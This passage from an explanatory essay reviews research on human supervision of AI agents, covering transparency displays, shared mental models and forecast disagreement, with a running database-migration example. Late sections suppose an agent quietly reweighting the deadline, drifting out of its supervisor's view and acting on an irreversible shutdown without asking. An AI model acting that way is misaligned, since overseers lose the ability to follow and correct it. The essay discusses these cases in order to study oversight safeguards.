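So the supervisor's forecast of 0.30 for a missed deadline is more trustworthy than her explanation of it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current attention, feelings and plans. If she says the progress display made her pessimistic, an evaluator can test this by giving other supervisors the same information, with and without the display. The evaluator could follow her reasoning during a rehearsal by asking her to think aloud. Explanations collected at the end, like those in ALMANAC, are more open to rationalisation.

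Her memory of a forecast is unreliable too, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the probabilities of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Some time after the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

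If the migration misses its deadline, the supervisor may remember her forecast as 0.45 instead of 0.30. The gap between her forecast and the agent's 0.10 would then appear to be 0.35 instead of 0.20, and she would seem to have foreseen the problem more clearly than she did. The agent's forecast is already logged with a timestamp, and hers should be too.

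## Does closer agreement improve results and supervision?

In human teams, similar mental models are associated with better performance, with a mean correlation of 0.33. That doesn't show that closing the 0.25 gap between the supervisor's and the agent's expectations of a clean finish would make this migration go better or help the supervisor catch errors sooner.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether closer agreement improves results and supervision. Such a test would take many pairs of supervisors and agents, bring expectations closer together in half of the pairs without making anyone better informed, and compare how their jobs turned out. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an agent showed an operator its plans, reasons and projections (the three SAT levels). Those displays changed both what operators knew and how much they agreed with the agent, so agreement may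 not explain the results.

### Rejecting bad plans

The IMPACT programme, funded by the US Department of Defense, studied an agent that planned missions for teams of unmanned vehicles. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), students could accept the agent's recommended plan or switch to its second choice, which was sometimes better. They saw the plan alone, with the agent's reasons, or with its reasons, projections and uncertainties.

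Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives results that work out as follows:

| The agent showed | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

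Students made better decisions with the fullest display, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Their trust in the agent also rose.

This is good evidence that disclosure helps, but it isn't clearly evidence that closer agreement does. If half of the agent's recommendations had been bad, going from the barest display to the fullest would have lowered the share of recommendations that students accepted from 61% to 54% and raised the share of correct decisions from 66% to 85%. The last step, from reasons to the fullest display, helped almost entirely because students disagreed with the agent more often when it was wrong.

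### Projections or uncertainty?

Mercado's fullest display added both projections and uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment which helped. Bhaskara credits the uncertainty. A message such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" could make someone examine a plan more closely, but so could a forecast that the vehicles will arrive late.

A follow-up study should have settled this. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the first of its three displays showed reasons, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. Performance was best with the third, and workload didn't rise, though students took longer to respond. That would suggest that showing uncertainty helps even when people can already see the projections.

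However, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, appear to describe the same experiment but list different displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons and uncertainty. If that description is right, the study had no separate condition for projections. The display with uncertainty did well in both accounts, so that finding is more certain.

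In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an early report on a similar display, operators seemed to find the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they performed better. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warned that showing uncertainty might also lower trust. A company that chooses its agent's display by asking supervisors which one they like could therefore remove the part that helps them catch mistakes.

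The Autonomous Squad Member programme separated the two more clearly. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people watched for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Everyone used four displays. The first showed basic information, and the next three successively added reasons, projections (such as arrival time and resource use) and uncertainty. The researchers tested awareness with questions like those in SAGAT.

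Adding projections improved people's answers about the robot's reasons and about what would happen to it next, and increased their trust. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in awareness and 10% in trust. Also showing uncertainty didn't improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

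Projections helped here and uncertainty didn't, whereas uncertainty seems to have helped in IMPACT. The tasks may explain the difference. IMPACT's students had to decide whether to accept a plan, and uncertainty gave them a reason to doubt it. The people watching the robot only had to know what it was doing. Some of the questions also asked about outcomes that the robot had projected, so a person could answer by reading the display. In the migration, a supervisor who reads "finish expected at 5:50" can repeat it when asked. She has learned what the agent expects, but her answer doesn't show whether she would notice if 5:50 were wrong.

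The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, since more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. But people still seem to react to an agent's errors when it shows its reasons. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research in which people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it had shown its reasoning.

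### When extra information backfires

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied whether showing people an agent's reasons stops them from accepting its advice too readily. In the first experiment, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from an agent called RoboLeader, while also answering messages and looking out for threats. Another 16 people started but didn't finish. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also saw the reason and how old the report was.

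The group that saw the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of the benefit. The age was hard to interpret, because an hour-old fog report might or might not still apply, and people seem to have responded to the ambiguity by going along with the agent. The two groups that accepted more wrong suggestions also reported more trust in RoboLeader, so ranking the displays by reported trust would have put them in nearly the wrong order.

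In Bhaskara's review, the group given reasons performed only marginally better overall than the group without them, when correct acceptances and correct rejections are combined. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took or how often they rejected good advice. The effect on workload is unclear. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), people rated their workload slightly lower as they saw more of the agent's reasoning, but physiological measures didn't match those ratings.

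In a second experiment, people could see hazards on both the original route and the suggested one. This time the agent's reasons had little effect on how readily people accepted bad advice, and personality mattered more. When the agent gave reasons, people who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation did better than people who scored high, but without reasons the two groups behaved alike. The reasons seemed to harm the complacent group more than they helped anyone else.

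RoboLeader showed no projections, but an earlier study by Wright and some of the same colleagues did. In that study, as Bhaskara describes it, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and tried to save resources. In one of the two experiments, people who saw a graph of how each choice would affect total consumption used significantly more fuel than people who saw only the agent's reasons. The other experiment found no difference in resource use.

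Summaries of this research can sound much more positive than the individual results. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, wrote that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent, citing the squad robot and IMPACT. Bhaskara, whose review also covers the convoy and route-planning studies, concludes that the findings "have not been clear-cut". Bhaskara's description fits the results better, because showing people the agent's reasons usually helped a little, while showing them more than that sometimes helped a lot and sometimes did harm.

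### An independent test of the three levels

Jessie Chen, who led the development of the SAT model, worked on all of those studies. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested the model independently with 180 people playing an online game. Players shot down missiles heading for cities and tried not to waste shots on the 30% that would miss. Six groups of 30 each got a different display. These are the changes in performance, in percentage points, when players aimed by themselves with the display instead of without it:

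| Display (SAT level) | Threatening missiles hit | Share of hits that were threats |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats (1) | −1 | −1 |
| Numbers giving priority (1) | +4 | +5 |
| Squares sized by priority (2) | +7 | +1 |
| Paths of the missiles (2) | +3 | +5 |
| The agent's planned order of targets (3) | −9 | −1 |
| Graph of recent performance (3) | 0 | +2 |

Showing the agent's plan was the worst option, and the level 3 displays brought no clear benefit. The displays did not significantly change workload or people's ratings of their own awareness.

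Projections can still be useful. Daronnat and colleagues count the missile paths as level 2, but a line showing where a missile is heading is effectively a forecast, and it was one of the better displays. The graph, which they count as level 3, mostly showed the player's performance so far. If the displays are grouped by content instead of level, the results suggest that forecasts of the world helped players, while a forecast of the agent's own moves hindered them. That would make sense in a game where players had to aim for themselves, whereas a supervisor who mostly watches has more use for the agent's plan.

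The players also played some sessions with an agent that aimed on their behalf and got 20% of its decisions wrong. The paper's statistical tests indicate that players who saw this agent's plan trusted it more than one other group did and took the controls less than three other groups did. But the discussion section reports both results in the opposite direction, so neither is very useful as evidence about supervision.

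### Telling people how their AI teammates work

Those displays showed people what an agent was doing or expecting. Researchers can also explain in advance how the agents behave and where they tend to go wrong, which gives people a better mental model of them. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) tested this in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* with 80 people, 20 in each of four groups. Each person had to place food and a generator in a storm-hit city over 12 rounds. One AI agent recommended a place for the food and another recommended a place for the generator, and each was right half the time.

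Each agent also made a map summarising the same data on flooding and no-go areas. For half of the participants, the two maps always matched, but both were wrong in six of the 12 rounds. For the rest, the maps conflicted in six rounds because one was wrong and the other was right. Some participants in each half received an explanation of how the agents worked.

People who had the explanation decided faster, looked up less information and agreed with the agents more, but they weren't any better at following good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. The explanation didn't affect the quality of people's decisions when the maps matched. When the maps conflicted, people who hadn't received it made significantly better decisions.

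Narayanan and Feigh think the unexplained conflict made people more vigilant, which fits the extra time and checking. They also point out that people with the explanation improved by about 1.0 percentage points per round over the 12 rounds, while the other group's improvement of 0.6 wasn't significant. Each figure has a margin of about 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be chance. People did find the conflicting maps less mentally demanding with the explanation. But the explanation would have seemed successful if judged by how much it increased agreement, even though decisions were no better in one condition and worse in the other.

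### The case against aiming for agreement

The supervisor can close the gap of 0.25 immediately by adopting the agent's forecast of 0.85. But if 60% of such migrations finish cleanly, this makes her forecast worse, raising her expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to about 0.30. She could easily make this mistake when the agent has just shown her a tidy plan and she has other work to do.

She would also lose the benefit of having two opinions. In the earlier 50-question example, she and the agent each got 40 right. They disagreed on seven questions, and the agent was wrong on four of those. If she had copied its answers, she would still have got 40 right and their agreement would have risen from 86% to 100%, but she would have had no sign of those four errors.

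On another six questions, they gave the same wrong answer, which closer agreement would not correct. Adding more agents may not help either, because the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly agreed before the work began, and when they agreed, they were usually wrong.

Lou and colleagues go further and argue, without testing it, that repeated communication can make things worse. Team members are usually assumed to correct each other gradually as they keep communicating. They think this can fail with an AI agent because the agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, its early choices can limit what is possible later, and it may learn from the person's reactions, which its own earlier output has already influenced.

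Suppose the agent reports at 3:30 that everything is on schedule. The supervisor has no other information, so she raises her forecast of a clean finish from 0.60 to 0.75. The agent takes her approval as a good sign and raises its own from 0.85 to 0.90. The gap between their forecasts has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.15, although neither of them has learned anything about the database. The agent may also have changed how it plans to handle a late finish, which they didn't discuss, so their plans for 5:40 could be drifting apart.

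Lou and colleagues describe a related problem, "oversight decoupling", in which the supervisor and the agent can share an accurate picture of the job while she loses track of how the agent is making its decisions. For example, both may know that 70% of the records have copied and that customers can log in, but she may not know that the agent has started to give the deadline more weight. They suggest requiring fresh approval at certain points, such as before the agent goes beyond the original task or does something irreversible. Such a rule would protect her at 5:40 whether or not she and the agent agreed at 3 pm.

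The supervisor and the agent still need to agree on who does what and when the agent must stop and ask. If she expects a message before any shutdown and the agent expects to go ahead unless she objects, the mismatch can cause an outage even if both have excellent forecasts. She can fix this with an instruction and a rehearsal. But an instruction can't make the network faster, so it seems better to let agreement on forecasts come from evidence.

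### Disagreement as a guide to where to look

Measuring the gap helps find errors, even for someone who doesn't want to close it. If two parties give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. In the 50-question example, checking the seven disagreements would uncover four of the agent's ten errors and three errors that only the supervisor made. Checking seven questions at random would uncover an average of 1.4 of the agent's errors.

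The example is invented, and there is little evidence on whether real supervisors benefit from looking where they disagree with an agent. Narayanan and Feigh's experiment is the closest evidence. People in it seem to have checked more and decided better when two sources conflicted without an explanation. But the conflict was between two agents, not between an agent and its supervisor. People who saw conflicting maps also always had one correct map, whereas matching maps were sometimes both wrong. The fair comparison is therefore between people with and without the explanation, which tests the effect of the explanation more than that of the disagreement. Lou and colleagues say lasting divergence may prompt people to reflect, but they have no data on this.

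A proper test would have supervisors give their forecasts before seeing the agent's, then make a fixed number of checks on each rehearsal. Some would check the points where their forecasts differed most from the agent's, some the points where the agent was least confident, and others a random selection. If the first group didn't find more errors than the others, or find them earlier, measuring the difference between forecasts would be a waste of effort for this purpose.

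In the meantime, a supervisor who uses disagreement this way should save some checks for the questions on which she and the agent agree, because those include the errors they share. In the example, six random checks among the 43 agreed answers would probably find only one of the six shared mistakes. But if all six mistakes came from a progress display that had stopped updating, finding one could be enough to reveal the others.
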